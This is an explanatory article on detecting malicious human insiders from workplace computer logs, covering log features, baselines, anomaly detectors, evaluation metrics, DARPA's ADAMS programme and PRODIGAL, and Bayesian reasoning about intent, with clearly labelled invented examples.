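# Detecting Malicious Insiders: Inferring Hidden Intent from Logs and Behaviour

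## Malicious insiders and what a detector can see

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises. Most are employees, but contractors, suppliers' technicians and anyone else with a valid badge or password also count. A malicious insider deliberately misuses that access. Insider threat detection is the attempt to find such people by analysing records of what they do, mainly computer logs of their work. Most of the research relies on invented or staged insiders because known cases are few and organisations are protective of their employees' data.

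Official definitions of insider threats cover more than malicious insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes people who used to have access and people who cause harm unintentionally. A careless insider may knowingly ignore a rule, for instance by holding a secure door open for a stranger, or may mistype an address and email a sensitive document to a competitor. That mistake can look identical to a deliberate leak in the mail log.

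A masquerader is someone acting through another person's account, whether an outsider with a stolen password or a colleague at an unlocked desk. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) traces the distinction between masqueraders and people who misuse their own accounts to a 1980 report by James Anderson, who ranked inside misusers by how hard they are to find in audit trails. Masqueraders were the easiest to find, followed by people who abuse their own privileges, and then by administrators who run the security controls and know how to avoid them. The ranking makes sense, since a masquerader rarely knows the account owner's habits. Some recent work drops the distinction. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), for example, counts a hijacked account as an insider whenever the two can't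 be told apart in the logs. That is reasonable for designing an alarm but less so for interpreting results, because success at catching masqueraders is weak evidence that a detector can catch people who misuse their own accounts.

The label "malicious" also reflects the organisation's point of view. Homoliak and colleagues count whistle-blowers as malicious insiders for classification, but decline to say whether loyalty to society excuses the breach.

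The main harms are sabotage, theft of intellectual property, fraud and disclosure of secrets. CERT, a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied insider cases since 2001 and drawn profiles from them. Saboteurs tend to be disgruntled technical staff with administrator rights. A typical act is planting a logic bomb, code that lies dormant until after the employee has left. Engineers and sales staff steal intellectual property, often material they handle every day, and take it to their next job. Fraud is more often the work of junior, non-technical staff with money troubles, and tends to last a long time. Disclosure covers both spying for a foreign state and leaking to the public. CISA adds workplace violence and terrorism to the list, and its revised guidance of September 2026 still covers violence alongside data loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's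 *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

These profiles describe only people who got caught. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) says CERT's collection contains more than 3,000 incidents, each of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. Insiders clever enough to escape notice are missing from it, and nobody knows how many there are.

Defences against intruders mostly enforce permission. A stranger breaks a rule just by trying to get in without a password, but an insider is allowed in. In *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013) give two reasons why insiders are hard to detect. The first is that insiders know the systems and are authorised to use them. The second, which they consider more important, is that malicious acts make up only a small part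 of what an insider does on those systems. Even those acts may consist of steps that would each be legitimate in another context.

### What the logs record

Senator and colleagues used SureView, a commercial product that runs on each workstation and records logons, file accesses, emails, instant messages, printing, web addresses visited and programs the user starts. In the company they studied, it produced roughly 1,000 records per person per day. Organisations can add logs from elsewhere in the network, such as remote connections, changes to account permissions and files copied to removable drives.

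Combining these sources is worth the effort because single events rarely look suspicious on their own. Gardner and colleagues describe an insider who disabled the antivirus program, installed malware, used it to get into her supervisor's computer and planted a logic bomb on a critical server. The organisation treated the events as isolated and did not follow up on any of them.

Some ways of taking data out bypass the computer. Gardner and colleagues find that email is the most common route in CERT's cases, with 141 incidents, followed by removable media with 90, but they also count 80 incidents involving paper and 42 involving word of mouth. Print logs may record some of the paper incidents, but conversations aren't logged.

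This invented example shows what a detector receives about a design engineer, Helen Marsh, for one Tuesday. The format follows *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017), which counts each kind of activity separately for different parts of the day.

| What Marsh does | What goes into the record |
|---|---|
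| Logs on at 08:51 | Logons, 6 a.m. to noon: 1 |
| Sends two drawings to a customer after lunch | Emails with attachments to outside addresses, noon to 6 p.m.: 2 |
| Prints four documents before going home | Print jobs, noon to 6 p.m.: 4 |
| Logs on again at 21:14 | Logons, 6 p.m. to midnight: 1 |
| Copies 46 files to a removable drive by 21:41 | Files copied to removable drives, 6 p.m. to midnight: 46 |

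Each number on the right is a feature. The row of numbers for one person on one day is a user-day, which is what detectors usually score. Tuor and colleagues use 408 such counts and add six facts about the person: role, project, functional unit, department, team and supervisor. Marsh's Tuesday becomes a list of 414 entries, and most of the counts are zero. Other designs keep a record for each action. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM with Explicit and Implicit Graph* (2025), for example, marks whether a file event happened on a weekend and counts words such as "key-logging" in the file.

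The daily summary serves its purpose of making Marsh easy to compare with her own past and with other engineers. But it omits the file names, the order of events within each broad time band, and the email in which her manager asked her to bring the drawings to a customer's site on Wednesday morning.

### From an action to an intention

Suppose that Marsh has never before copied more than three files in a day or logged on after seven in the evening. Against that baseline, her Tuesday is unusual, and a detector would give it a high anomaly score. The score would not show whether the activity was malicious, because the log would contain the same 414 entries if she were preparing for the customer visit, backing up her work before a new laptop arrives, or leaving for a competitor, or if someone else were using her account.

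Intent is therefore a hidden variable, which influences what people do but is not recorded in any log. Inferring it takes two steps. The first is to identify unusual behaviour from the log, and data for this are plentiful because every employee generates a new record each day. The second is to infer malice from the unusual behaviour. This is harder because an analyst needs some idea of how often malicious people and innocent people each produce a day like the one observed, and records of malicious people are scarce.

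Either inference can be wrong when the other is right. If Marsh stole only drawings she opens every week, a few at a time during office hours, her record would stay ordinary and the detector would not flag her. If she is only visiting a customer, the detector has correctly flagged unusual activity, but it would still be wrong to accuse her.

Information from outside the computer can help an analyst infer malice. Senator and colleagues mention personnel records, organisational charts, project assignments and working hours as context that would explain many apparent anomalies. Gardner and colleagues add disciplinary records, travel reports and anonymous tips. In CERT's cases, the most common sources of stress on the insider were termination (375 incidents) and resignation (245). A resignation letter would change how an analyst interprets Marsh's evening, but it would not settle the question,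 because most people who resign steal nothing.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose Marsh's company employs 500 people and a detector ranks all 10,000 of their user-days over 20 working days. Ten of those user-days contain malicious activity. The analysts have time to examine five a day, so they look at the top 100.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 9,896 | 9,900 |
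| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The investigation budget is the share of cases that analysts have time to examine, here 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, here 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious, here 6 out of 100, or 6%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the detector flags, here 94 out of 9,990, or 0.94%. Precision and the false positive rate both reflect the same 94 mistakes, but a vendor who quotes only the false positive rate will make the detector sound very good.

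F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It stays close to the smaller of the two, and here it is about 0.11. Lift is the share of malicious cases in the flagged set divided by their share of all user-days (the base rate). Here those shares are 6% and 0.1%, so the lift is 60.

The remaining common measure, AUC, depends on the full ranking, not only on the cut at 100. It is the probability that a random malicious day ranks above a random innocent one, so random ordering gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The table contains 10 × 9,990 = 99,900 such pairs. If the six detected days rank at the top and the four missed ones fall just below the cut, the AUC is 0.996. If the 94 innocent days above the cut outrank the six, and the four missed ones come last, it is 0.59. Every other measure above is the same for both rankings, so a high AUC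 alone is of little use to an analyst who can review only a small number of days.

Recall also depends on the unit of counting. If the ten malicious days belong to two people, and the six flagged days include at least one from each, recall is 60% by user-day and 100% by person. A flag also doesn't amount to a detection until somebody recognises what it means. Tuor and colleagues assume that an analyst who sees a true case will always judge it correctly, which is optimistic given the four stories about Marsh.

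### The ADAMS programme

The largest public attempt to build and test such detectors came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. American counter-intelligence had already dealt with serious insider cases. Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency each spied for years before their arrests, in 1994 for Ames and 2001 for the other two, and investigators identified them mainly through informants, money and colleagues' suspicions. In November 2009, Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. In July 2010, the Army charged the intelligence analyst now known as Chelsea Manning with leaking classified video footage to WikiLeaks. Dark Reading's *DARPA Developing Tech To Stop Insider Threats* (2010) discussed this case alongside DARPA's plans.

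DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS)* (2010), the call for proposals of 22 October, uses Hasan as its example. Investigators were searching his computer and email accounts after the shooting, and DARPA wanted software that would find such evidence beforehand. Fort Hood had about 65,000 personnel, and a year of their emails and text messages alone would form a network of about 4.7 billion links. DARPA was looking for people who had started out as "good guys" and then turned. A detector that compares people with their own past is suited to finding them, but it is much less suited to finding a spy who joined in order to spy, because there is no innocent past to compare.

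The performance targets in the call were also modest. DARPA's example assumed that 0.1% of users are malicious, that a fifth of those are active on any day, and that one operator can do 60 five-minute reviews a day. In a population of 50,000, that means ten active malicious users. If one alert in 100 is real, finding all ten takes 1,000 alerts a day and about 16 operators; at one in 200, it takes 33 operators. DARPA suggested these ratios as yearly milestones, first 0.5% and then 1%, so even the higher target allowed 99 false alarms for every real one. It called the measure "sensitivity", which usually means recall, but the measure it described is precision. A full investigation takes far longer than five minutes. In Robinson's *Georgia Tech Helps to Develop System That Will Detect Insider Threats* (2011), David Bader, one of the programme's researchers, estimated that analysts could handle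 about five anomalies a day out of thousands.

DARPA planned to start ADAMS in March 2011. Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* puts the launch in that summer and a first demonstration in October. Press accounts usually give the cost as 35 million dollars, which matches the estimate in the call for proposals for about two years of research. The team that included Bader and Senator received nine million dollars from the programme. ADAMS ended in August 2014, and DARPA lists it as complete.

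The call required real data and described synthetic data, meaning logs produced by a simulation, as "not acceptable as a substitute". Much of the research has used synthetic data anyway, especially CERT's datasets about invented companies. Whoever builds a simulation has to decide what malicious behaviour looks like. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), malicious characters log on between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. on about 45% of their active days, while careless ones never produce a suspicious logon. Employees in a real office are unlikely to divide so neatly. Other researchers have recruited volunteers and told some of them to steal or sabotage. ADAMS itself used red-team inserts, which are staged malicious activity that experts add to the logs of real employees. To use the inserts as a test, Senator and colleagues had to treat everything else in the company's logs as innocent, which they justified on the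 grounds that real malicious insiders are rare.

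## How logs become a ranking of suspicious days and people

A detector starts from user-days like Marsh's, compares each feature with a baseline, combines the comparisons into one anomaly score and sorts the scores so that an analyst can start at the top. The choices made at each step move people up or down the list.

### Features and baselines

Senator and colleagues named their ADAMS system PRODIGAL. To choose its features, they consulted a retired US intelligence operations officer, who listed what a malicious insider might do to information or systems (destroy, corrupt, misuse or steal them) and five stages of doing it, from exploration to escape. The team looked for traces of each in SureView's records and settled on more than 100 features. Most are counts, such as attachments sent or workstations logged on to. Another 28 are ratios, such as file events on removable drives divided by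 all file events. Ratios distinguish people who have the same counts. For example, 40 file events on removable drives are 80% of the day's total for someone with 50 file events, but 2% for someone with 2,000.

The count still needs a baseline. Suppose Tom Reyes works at Marsh's company, in a team that delivers drawings to building sites on removable drives. Reyes does the scheduling and copies few files himself. Over his last 20 working days he copied between 0 and 6 a day, with a median of 2. On Thursday he copied 40. His 15 teammates copied a median of 35 that day, and nine of them copied fewer than he did.

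| Baseline for Reyes's 40 files | Median | Difference from median | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own last 20 working days | 2 | +38 | 100 |
| His teammates on the same day | 35 | +5 | 60 |
| Everyone in the company on the same day | 0 | +40 | 98 |

Reyes's Thursday is extreme compared with his own past but only slightly above the middle for his team. Both comparisons are valid, and the choice depends on which kind of insider the organisation is worried about. Comparing him with his own past suits DARPA's aim of catching people who turn, while comparing him with his team is better for catching someone who has always taken more than the job requires. Using the team baseline avoids an investigation if Reyes is covering for a sick colleague, but if he is stealing, he goes unnoticed among people who copy 35 files a day for good reasons.

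PRODIGAL took some peer groups from the staff directory. It derived others from the data, using an algorithm that groups people who communicate or share resources such as printers. The derived groups help when someone's official team is not the group they work with.

Senator and colleagues tried both differences from the median and percentiles, and got their best results from percentiles of each user's own days. One extreme day in the past does not stretch a percentile scale, but the scale also doesn't show how far a day exceeds the others. Reyes would score 100 whether he copied 7 files or 4,000.

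People's habits also change over time, so *Anomaly Detection for Insider Threats Using Unsupervised Ensembles* (Le and Zincir-Heywood, 2021) compares each user only with their own most recent 7, 30 or 60 days. A short window adapts to a new project, but also to gradual theft. Someone who raises their daily copying by one file each week stays about two files above the median of the past 30 days, even though after a year they copy 52 more files a day than when they started.

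Another option is to divide the difference from the mean by the usual spread. In *Wavelet-Aware Anomaly Detection in Multi-Channel User Logs*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) count each type of activity in each hour and calculate |x − μ| ÷ σ, where x is the count and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across normal examples. If the mean in Reyes's team is 35 files and the standard deviation is 10, his deviation is 0.5. Their program shrinks counts whose deviation is below a threshold and enlarges the rest, so that office-hours logons do not obscure rarer events. The method needs examples that somebody has already certified as normal.

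### From scores to a shortlist

Once every user-day has a score, the investigation budget, meaning the share of user-days that analysts can check, sets the threshold for an alert. Le and Zincir-Heywood calculate that for one of CERT's simulated companies, which has 1,000 employees, a 1% budget produces about 3,300 alerts over the whole dataset, or seven a day. Scoring whole weeks instead of days gives analysts fewer rows to check but makes them wait longer for each alert. The threshold depends only on the ranking, so a 1% budget flags 1% of user-days even in a month when everybody is innocent.

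Analysts investigate people, so they also need to turn scores for days into scores for people. The usual rule is to give each person the score of their most suspicious day. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) supports rules of this kind, since a malicious campaign tends to show up in a few very unusual periods, which an average over months would dilute. However, a single false alarm can then make an innocent person look suspicious. If a detector flags 1% of innocent days at random, an innocent employee has an 18% chance of at least one flag in 20 working days.

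### Scoring a day

Ranking days and people requires combining a hundred features into one number. The detectors below do this without labelled examples of malicious insiders, on the assumption that malicious days are rare and differ from ordinary ones.

**Gaussian mixtures.** One approach is to estimate how common a day like this is. A Gaussian mixture model treats user-days as a cloud of points with one axis per feature, and fits several overlapping bell-shaped clusters to the cloud:

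p(x) = w₁N₁(x) + w₂N₂(x) + … + w_K N_K(x)

Here x is the list of features for one day, each N is the bell curve of one cluster, and the weights w add up to 1. Days with lower density p(x) rank higher, so −log p(x) can serve as the anomaly score. The model can misjudge days that fall between clusters. In a company with office staff and site staff, someone who splits the day between the two may get a high score for an ordinary job. PRODIGAL included a version that fills in some of these gaps by averaging many mixtures, each fitted to a different random resample of the data, with the number of clusters varying between them. Averaging doesn't help detect theft that falls inside a crowded cluster, because the density there is high and the day ranks low.

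**Local outlier factor.** A single density for the whole company also penalises small groups with varied work, whose days are always rare. Local outlier factor (LOF) compares a day with its nearest neighbours instead. Le and Zincir-Heywood give the calculation in three steps:

reach(x, y) = the larger of the distance from x to y and the distance from y to its own k-th neighbour

density(x) = 1 ÷ the average reach from x to its k nearest neighbours

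LOF(x) = the average density of those neighbours ÷ density(x)

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 is ordinary. If a day lies five units from its neighbours, and those neighbours lie one unit from their own, the day's LOF is about 5.

LOF is poorly suited to office logs. Many user-days are identical, for instance when people log on and do little else, and the distance between identical points is zero, so the density formula can end up dividing by zero. Duplicates also slow the search for neighbours. Senator and colleagues report that standard LOF ran out of memory at 20,000 points, while their replacement, which merges duplicates into single points, handles more than 10 million. Irrelevant features also harm LOF's rankings, which deteriorated sharply when Friedland, Gentzel and Jensen (2014), in *Classifier-Adjusted Density Estimation for Anomaly Detection and One-Class Classification*, added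 up to 80 features of pure noise to five informative ones. Repeated theft can also escape detection. Le and Zincir-Heywood use 20 neighbours, so if an insider steals in the same way on 21 days, each of those days has 20 similar neighbours and looks normal.

**Isolation forest** measures how easily a day can be separated from the others, without estimating density. A tree picks a random feature, cuts its range at a random point, and repeats this on each side until every day is alone. A day's score is the average number of cuts needed to isolate it over many trees, and the days with the fewest cuts rank highest. Le and Zincir-Heywood use 200 trees with up to 256 user-days in each. Suppose one tree contains Reyes's Thursday, with 40 copies, and 255 days with between 0 and 6. If the tree's first cut is at a random point in the copying feature's range of 0 to 40, it has a 34 in 40 chance (85%)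 of isolating Thursday.

But with 500 features, the chance that a tree's first cut uses that feature is 1 in 500. Because each cut uses only one feature, a day with an odd combination of ordinary values can also take many cuts to isolate. In one of Le and Zincir-Heywood's tests, which had only five insiders, the forest needed an 8% investigation budget to find the same share of insiders that an autoencoder found with 0.1%.

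**Autoencoder.** An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Le and Zincir-Heywood's version squeezes 500 daily features through a middle layer of about 62 numbers. The network can't store everything in so little space, so it keeps the patterns that recur in most of the data and rebuilds unfamiliar days badly. With r for the rebuilt list, the score is the distance between the two:

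e(x) = √[(x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (x_d − r_d)²]

Beadles and Cain point out that most entries in such data are zeros, so training mainly rewards the network for reproducing inactivity. If 400 empty entries are each off by 0.1 and the copying count is off by 1.5, the empty entries add 4 to the sum of squared errors, while the copying count adds only 2.25. To fix this, they split the data into a mask, which records whether anything happened, and values, which record how much. Errors in the values count only where something happened, and the final score is a weighted sum of the mask error and the value error.

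On simulated attacks, Beadles and Cain found that the mask accounted for most of the detection in short episodes and that the values began to contribute in longer ones. This is useful for understanding the data, but it isn't a fair trial of a detector, because they picked the two weights by checking which combination did best on the test answers, which a company without confirmed insiders doesn't have.

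**Cross-prediction.** Features tend to move together. Someone who opens many files usually saves many as well, and a day with 60 print jobs and no opened files would be strange even if both numbers were common separately. PRODIGAL's cross-prediction detector trains one model per feature to predict it from all the others, and scores the day as

1 − P(x₁ | the rest) × P(x₂ | the rest) × … × P(x_J | the rest)

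The score rises as more features take values that the other features do not predict. The method drops features that the others cannot predict, so it misses theft visible only in those features. It also misses an insider who does more of everything in the usual proportions.

**Artificial anomalies.** Another way to learn which combinations are normal, which takes less work, is to create artificial days that lack them. The program draws the number of copies from one real day, the number of print jobs from another, and so on, so each number is realistic but the relationships among them are lost. A classifier then learns to tell real days from artificial ones. Senator and colleagues called their version relational pseudo-anomaly detection (RPAD), and later papers call it classifier-adjusted density estimation (CADE). *One-Class Classification by Combining Density and Class Probability Estimation*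 (Hempstalk, Frank and Witten, 2008) had described the general method earlier.

Let a(x) be the density of artificial days, p(x) the density of real ones, and c(x) the classifier's probability that x is real. If the training data contain equal numbers of each, Bayes' theorem gives c(x) = p(x) ÷ [p(x) + a(x)]. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = a(x) × c(x) ÷ [1 − c(x)]

Suppose two days have the same a(x). If the classifier gives the first day a 90% probability of being real, its density is 9 × a(x). If it gives the second day a 10% probability, its density is a(x) ÷ 9. The second day's density is 81 times lower, so it ranks far higher.

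The classifier's output alone means little for a day unlike anything in the training data, real or artificial. Multiplying it by a(x) lowers such a day's estimated density, as it should. Friedland and colleagues tried 15 combinations of density and classifier, and the multiplication improved the average result for all of them.

Discarding features that vary little across the company is also risky. When Senator and colleagues removed 29 such features, RPAD's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793, since those features mattered in combination with others. Like other density methods, RPAD will still give a low score to a thief whose day resembles a common kind of working day, because its artificial days represent combinations that are absent from the company rather than theft in particular.

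### What order adds

Daily totals are the same whether someone deletes old files and then copies new ones to a drive, or copies files and then deletes the originals. A simple remedy is to count short runs of actions instead of single ones. PRODIGAL had a detector that did this and ranked a sequence highly if its runs had little in common with those of even the most similar sequences.

Hidden Markov models go further. They assume that a user moves among unobserved states, which might correspond to drafting, correspondence and administration, and that each state makes some actions more likely than others. The probability of a sequence a₁ … a_T is a sum over all possible paths through the states:

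P(a₁ … a_T) = Σ P(s₁) P(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) P(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(s_T | s_{T−1}) P(a_T | s_T)

Le and Zincir-Heywood describe work by Rashid and colleagues, who fitted hidden Markov models to users' weekly sequences of activity and looked for weeks with low probability. In these models the next state depends only on the present one, so they easily miss the connection between two related acts separated by a lot of routine work. The hidden states represent patterns of activity, not motives.

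A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a running summary of earlier events, which lets it connect acts further apart. It predicts each action from those before it, and the score is the total surprise:

−log P(a₁) − log P(a₂ | a₁) − … − log P(a_T | a₁ … a_{T−1})

With natural logarithms, an action the network gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the score, and one it gave a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. *INSIGHT-LLM* (Song and Zheng, 2025) credits Tuor and colleagues with this kind of scoring.

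Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, compare every event in a window directly with every other. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, arrange each simulated employee's history as 501 days, with up to nine sessions a day and 35 features per session. They train a transformer to rebuild the histories of innocent users, then pass its errors to LOF, an isolation forest or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal cases. The transformer far outperformed an autoencoder that worked from an ordinary table. But an autoencoder given the same arrangement of data did about as well, so most of the gain seems to have come from the arrangement.

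Many sequence models turn each event into a numeric code. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the activity type's number by 24 and adds the hour. If connecting a removable drive is type 6, doing so at 9 p.m. becomes 6 × 24 + 21 = 165. A string of codes preserves the order of events but doesn't directly show how often the user normally does each activity, which was the strength of the old daily counts.

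Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MV-Gate*, put that information back. For each event they count how many recent windows lack the same code. With windows of 1, 3 and 7 steps, an event absent from two of them scores 2. They also compare its short-term frequency with its long-term frequency:

f = (short-term rate − long-term rate) ÷ long-term rate

An event that occurred 3 times in the last 3 days and 10 times in the last 30 has daily rates of 1 and 0.33, so f is about 2. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. For an action the user has never done before, both rates and f are zero, so the design also needs the novelty count. The network combines the two signals into a number between 0 and 1 that adjusts how strongly the transformer attends to each event.

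*MV-Gate* learns from sequences already labelled as malicious or innocent, unlike PRODIGAL's anomaly detectors. Labels make the task much easier, and data from simulated companies already includes them. In a real company, a detector that depends on labels can learn only from the few insiders somebody has already caught.

### What relationships add

Suppose Marsh logs on once to a server that only the finance department uses. Her logon count barely changes, and her count of distinct machines, if her company keeps one, rises by one. A graph shows more clearly what is unusual about the logon. *A Survey of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks for Cybersecurity Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which users, machines, processes and resources are nodes, and logons, file accesses and changes of privilege are the links between them. Marsh's logon adds a link between two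 parts of the graph that previously had few links between them.

Graphs can also show groups. If three people each steal a third of a design, each one may look nearly normal, and the links among them may be the best clue that they are working together. PRODIGAL built separate networks from email, printing, web use and logons, and could start with a few suspicious people and find others closely connected with them.

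Yumlembam and colleagues use a graph whose nodes are actions instead of people. They cut each logon session into pieces of up to 50 actions and link actions that follow one another or are related by type. These rules may miss useful connections, so the program also learns a second graph from similarities among the actions' features. A graph neural network combines each action's description with information from its neighbours, and an LSTM then processes the sequence in both directions. The program hides one action at a time, estimates its probability from the rest, and flags it if the probability is low.

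Reading in both directions improves the estimate, but it requires knowing what the user did next, so the method suits investigating a session afterwards rather than stopping a theft in progress. Graph methods in general also have trouble with legitimate change, because a transfer to another department or the start of a joint project creates many new links at once, much as an insider does when exploring unfamiliar systems.

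Song and Zheng's INSIGHT-LLM combines several of these approaches. Separate networks encode the text of messages, their emotional tone, the sequence of actions and the graph of relationships. A language model fine-tuned on labelled cases then makes the final judgement. In a preliminary experiment, detectors that used only one of these four inputs either missed some types of threat or did poorly overall, which supports combining detectors even when each is simple.

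### The PRODIGAL ensemble

*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) lists 40 detectors that score user-days. The detectors include most of the methods above, along with indicators for single types of activity and scenario detectors for particular kinds of insider. Analysts cannot work with 40 rankings. The team could not simply pick the best detector either, because a different one performed best in most months, and they learned which only after seeing the answers.

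The team therefore used an algorithm that builds one ranking without labels:

1. Take the top 1% of user-days from each detector. Give every day that appears in at least one of these sets a 1, and every other day a 0. This is the consensus.
2. Calculate the correlation (Pearson's r) between each detector's scores and the consensus. Start the ensemble with the detector that correlates best.
3. Find the remaining detector that correlates least with the current ensemble, and average its scores with those already in.
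4. Keep the new detector if the ensemble's correlation with the consensus has not fallen. Otherwise discard it. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no detectors remain.

The following invented example has three detectors and five user-days. Only the top day from each detector enters the consensus, which keeps the example small.

| Day | Copying | Logon hours | Web use | Consensus | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
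| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |

The copying detector has the highest correlation with the consensus, 0.73, so the algorithm selects it first. The web-use detector has a correlation of −0.32 with the copying detector, and the logon-hours detector has one of 0.64. The algorithm tries web use next because its correlation is lower. Averaging copying and web use raises the correlation with the consensus to 0.98, so the algorithm keeps web use. Adding logon hours would lower the correlation to 0.93, so the algorithm discards that detector. The final order is D, A, B, E, C.

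Detectors that disagree are preferred because averaging them lets some of their mistakes cancel out. Each detector has biases that come from its features and its model, and two detectors with the same biases would reinforce each other's mistakes. Despite its name, the "consensus" includes any day that at least one detector selects. In a month with 150,000 user-days, each detector can select 1,500.

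Goldberg and colleagues found that the ensemble usually performed nearly as well as the month's best detector, although that detector was in the ensemble in only 4 of 16 months. They suspect that the best detector still contributes by helping to shape the consensus, and planned simulations to test this. The algorithm measures agreement among detectors and uses no information about who is actually malicious. If a company-wide stocktaking makes the same innocent people look odd to most detectors, the algorithm will rank those people at the top.

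Le and Zincir-Heywood combine their four detectors more simply. They convert scores to percentiles and take either the average or the maximum, or they flag a day if at least two, three or four detectors vote for it. The maximum catches an insider whom only one detector flags, but it also lets through every detector's false alarms. Requiring more votes reduces false alarms but misses that insider.

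PRODIGAL was slow to produce rankings. On a server with 40 processors, a month of data could take ten days to load, two days to turn into features and seven days to score. A separate version for security staff ran weekly on the latest four weeks of data.

### What a high rank means

If Reyes's Thursday ranks twelfth out of 150,000 user-days, the ensemble scored eleven days as more unusual. The rank is not a probability that he is malicious, and the twelfth-ranked day in a quiet month may be much less unusual than the twelfth-ranked day in a busy one. Friedland and colleagues explicitly limit the task to ranking cases by low density, and set aside whether the results would interest a specialist.

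Many of the results are innocent. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes a "tremendous" volume of atypical but benign activity in organisations, and argues that anomaly detection alone neglects intent, trust and the context of communications. None of the formulas has a term for motive, so Reyes's rank, like Marsh's score, does not show the reason for the copying.

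## From unusual behaviour to hidden intent

Behaviour is evidence of malice only to the extent that malicious people are likelier than innocent people to produce it. Bayes' theorem expresses this as odds:

P(malicious | behaviour) ÷ P(innocent | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | malicious) ÷ P(behaviour | innocent)] × [P(malicious) ÷ P(innocent)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the behaviour should change an analyst's opinion. A ratio of 1 should not change it. The second bracket is the odds of malice before anyone sees the behaviour. Malicious insiders are so rare that innocence is often still the more likely explanation, even when the ratio is high.

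Anomaly detectors estimate only one term of the ratio, P(behaviour | innocent), because almost all the records they learn from come from innocent people. Employees very rarely print 300 flyers for a charity run, but thieves are no more likely to do so than anyone else, so the ratio is about 1.

Marsh copied 46 files to a removable drive on Tuesday evening. This is more informative because thieves do copy files, but how informative it is depends on what else the analyst knows. The numbers in this table are invented.

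| What else the analyst knows | Such evenings per 10,000 (innocent people) | Such evenings per 10,000 (thieves) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 500 | 50 |
| Marsh gets a new laptop tomorrow | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1.25 |
| Marsh has a project deadline tomorrow | 100 | 500 | 5 |
| Marsh resigned on Monday | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |

The new laptop removes nearly all the suspicion, because one innocent employee in five would copy files the night before getting one. The resignation weakens the evidence from the copying, since innocent leavers also copy files, such as samples of their own work. But resigning is itself evidence. If 20% of thieves' days fall within a notice period, compared with only 1% of innocent people's days, the resignation has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying this by 10, the ratio for copying among leavers, gives a combined ratio of 200.

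A company could use its logs to estimate roughly how often innocent employees behave in a given way, but it has too few confirmed thieves to estimate how often thieves do. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with case studies, psychology, and experiments that assign volunteers an innocent or malicious intent. They have also set traps that innocent employees very rarely trigger.

### Detectors built around a goal

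*Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders*, which summarises a workshop for the US intelligence community, separates an insider's motives from the actions they lead to and the observable traces of those actions. A scenario detector follows the same path forwards. Its designers choose a goal, work out what someone pursuing it would do, and search the logs for the traces. For PRODIGAL, Young, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Use of Domain Knowledge to Detect Insider Threats in Computer Activities* (2013), arranged malicious activity by three goals and five stages:

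| Stage | Destruction | Misuse or corruption | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Locate weak points | Locate access points | Locate data |
| Experimentation | Try insertions | Try modifications | Try access |
| Exploitation | None | None | Gather the data in one place |
| Execution | Plant malware | Modify data | Remove the data |
| Escape and evasion | Shift the blame | Falsify the books | Disguise the movement |

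One entry in this table is weak evidence, since employees locate data every day, but several entries from the same column are harder to explain innocently.

The team's "Ambitious Leader" detector is for an insider who recruits colleagues to steal intellectual property, with each of them taking only a few files. It works in five steps:

1. Keep only the user-days with enough file activity.
2. For each user, add up the file activity of everyone with whom that user exchanges instant messages, and then add the user's own.
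3. Convert the totals into ratios, such as distinct files to all files, so that groups of different sizes are comparable.
4. Find the users whose file types resemble a manager's, and score each user-day against them.
5. Count phrases in the instant messages that fit the plot, and combine this count with the anomaly score.

The second step counters the group's strategy. Four people who take 12 files each may each look ordinary, but their leader's combined record covers all 48. The fourth step keeps managers from standing out just because they do managers' work.

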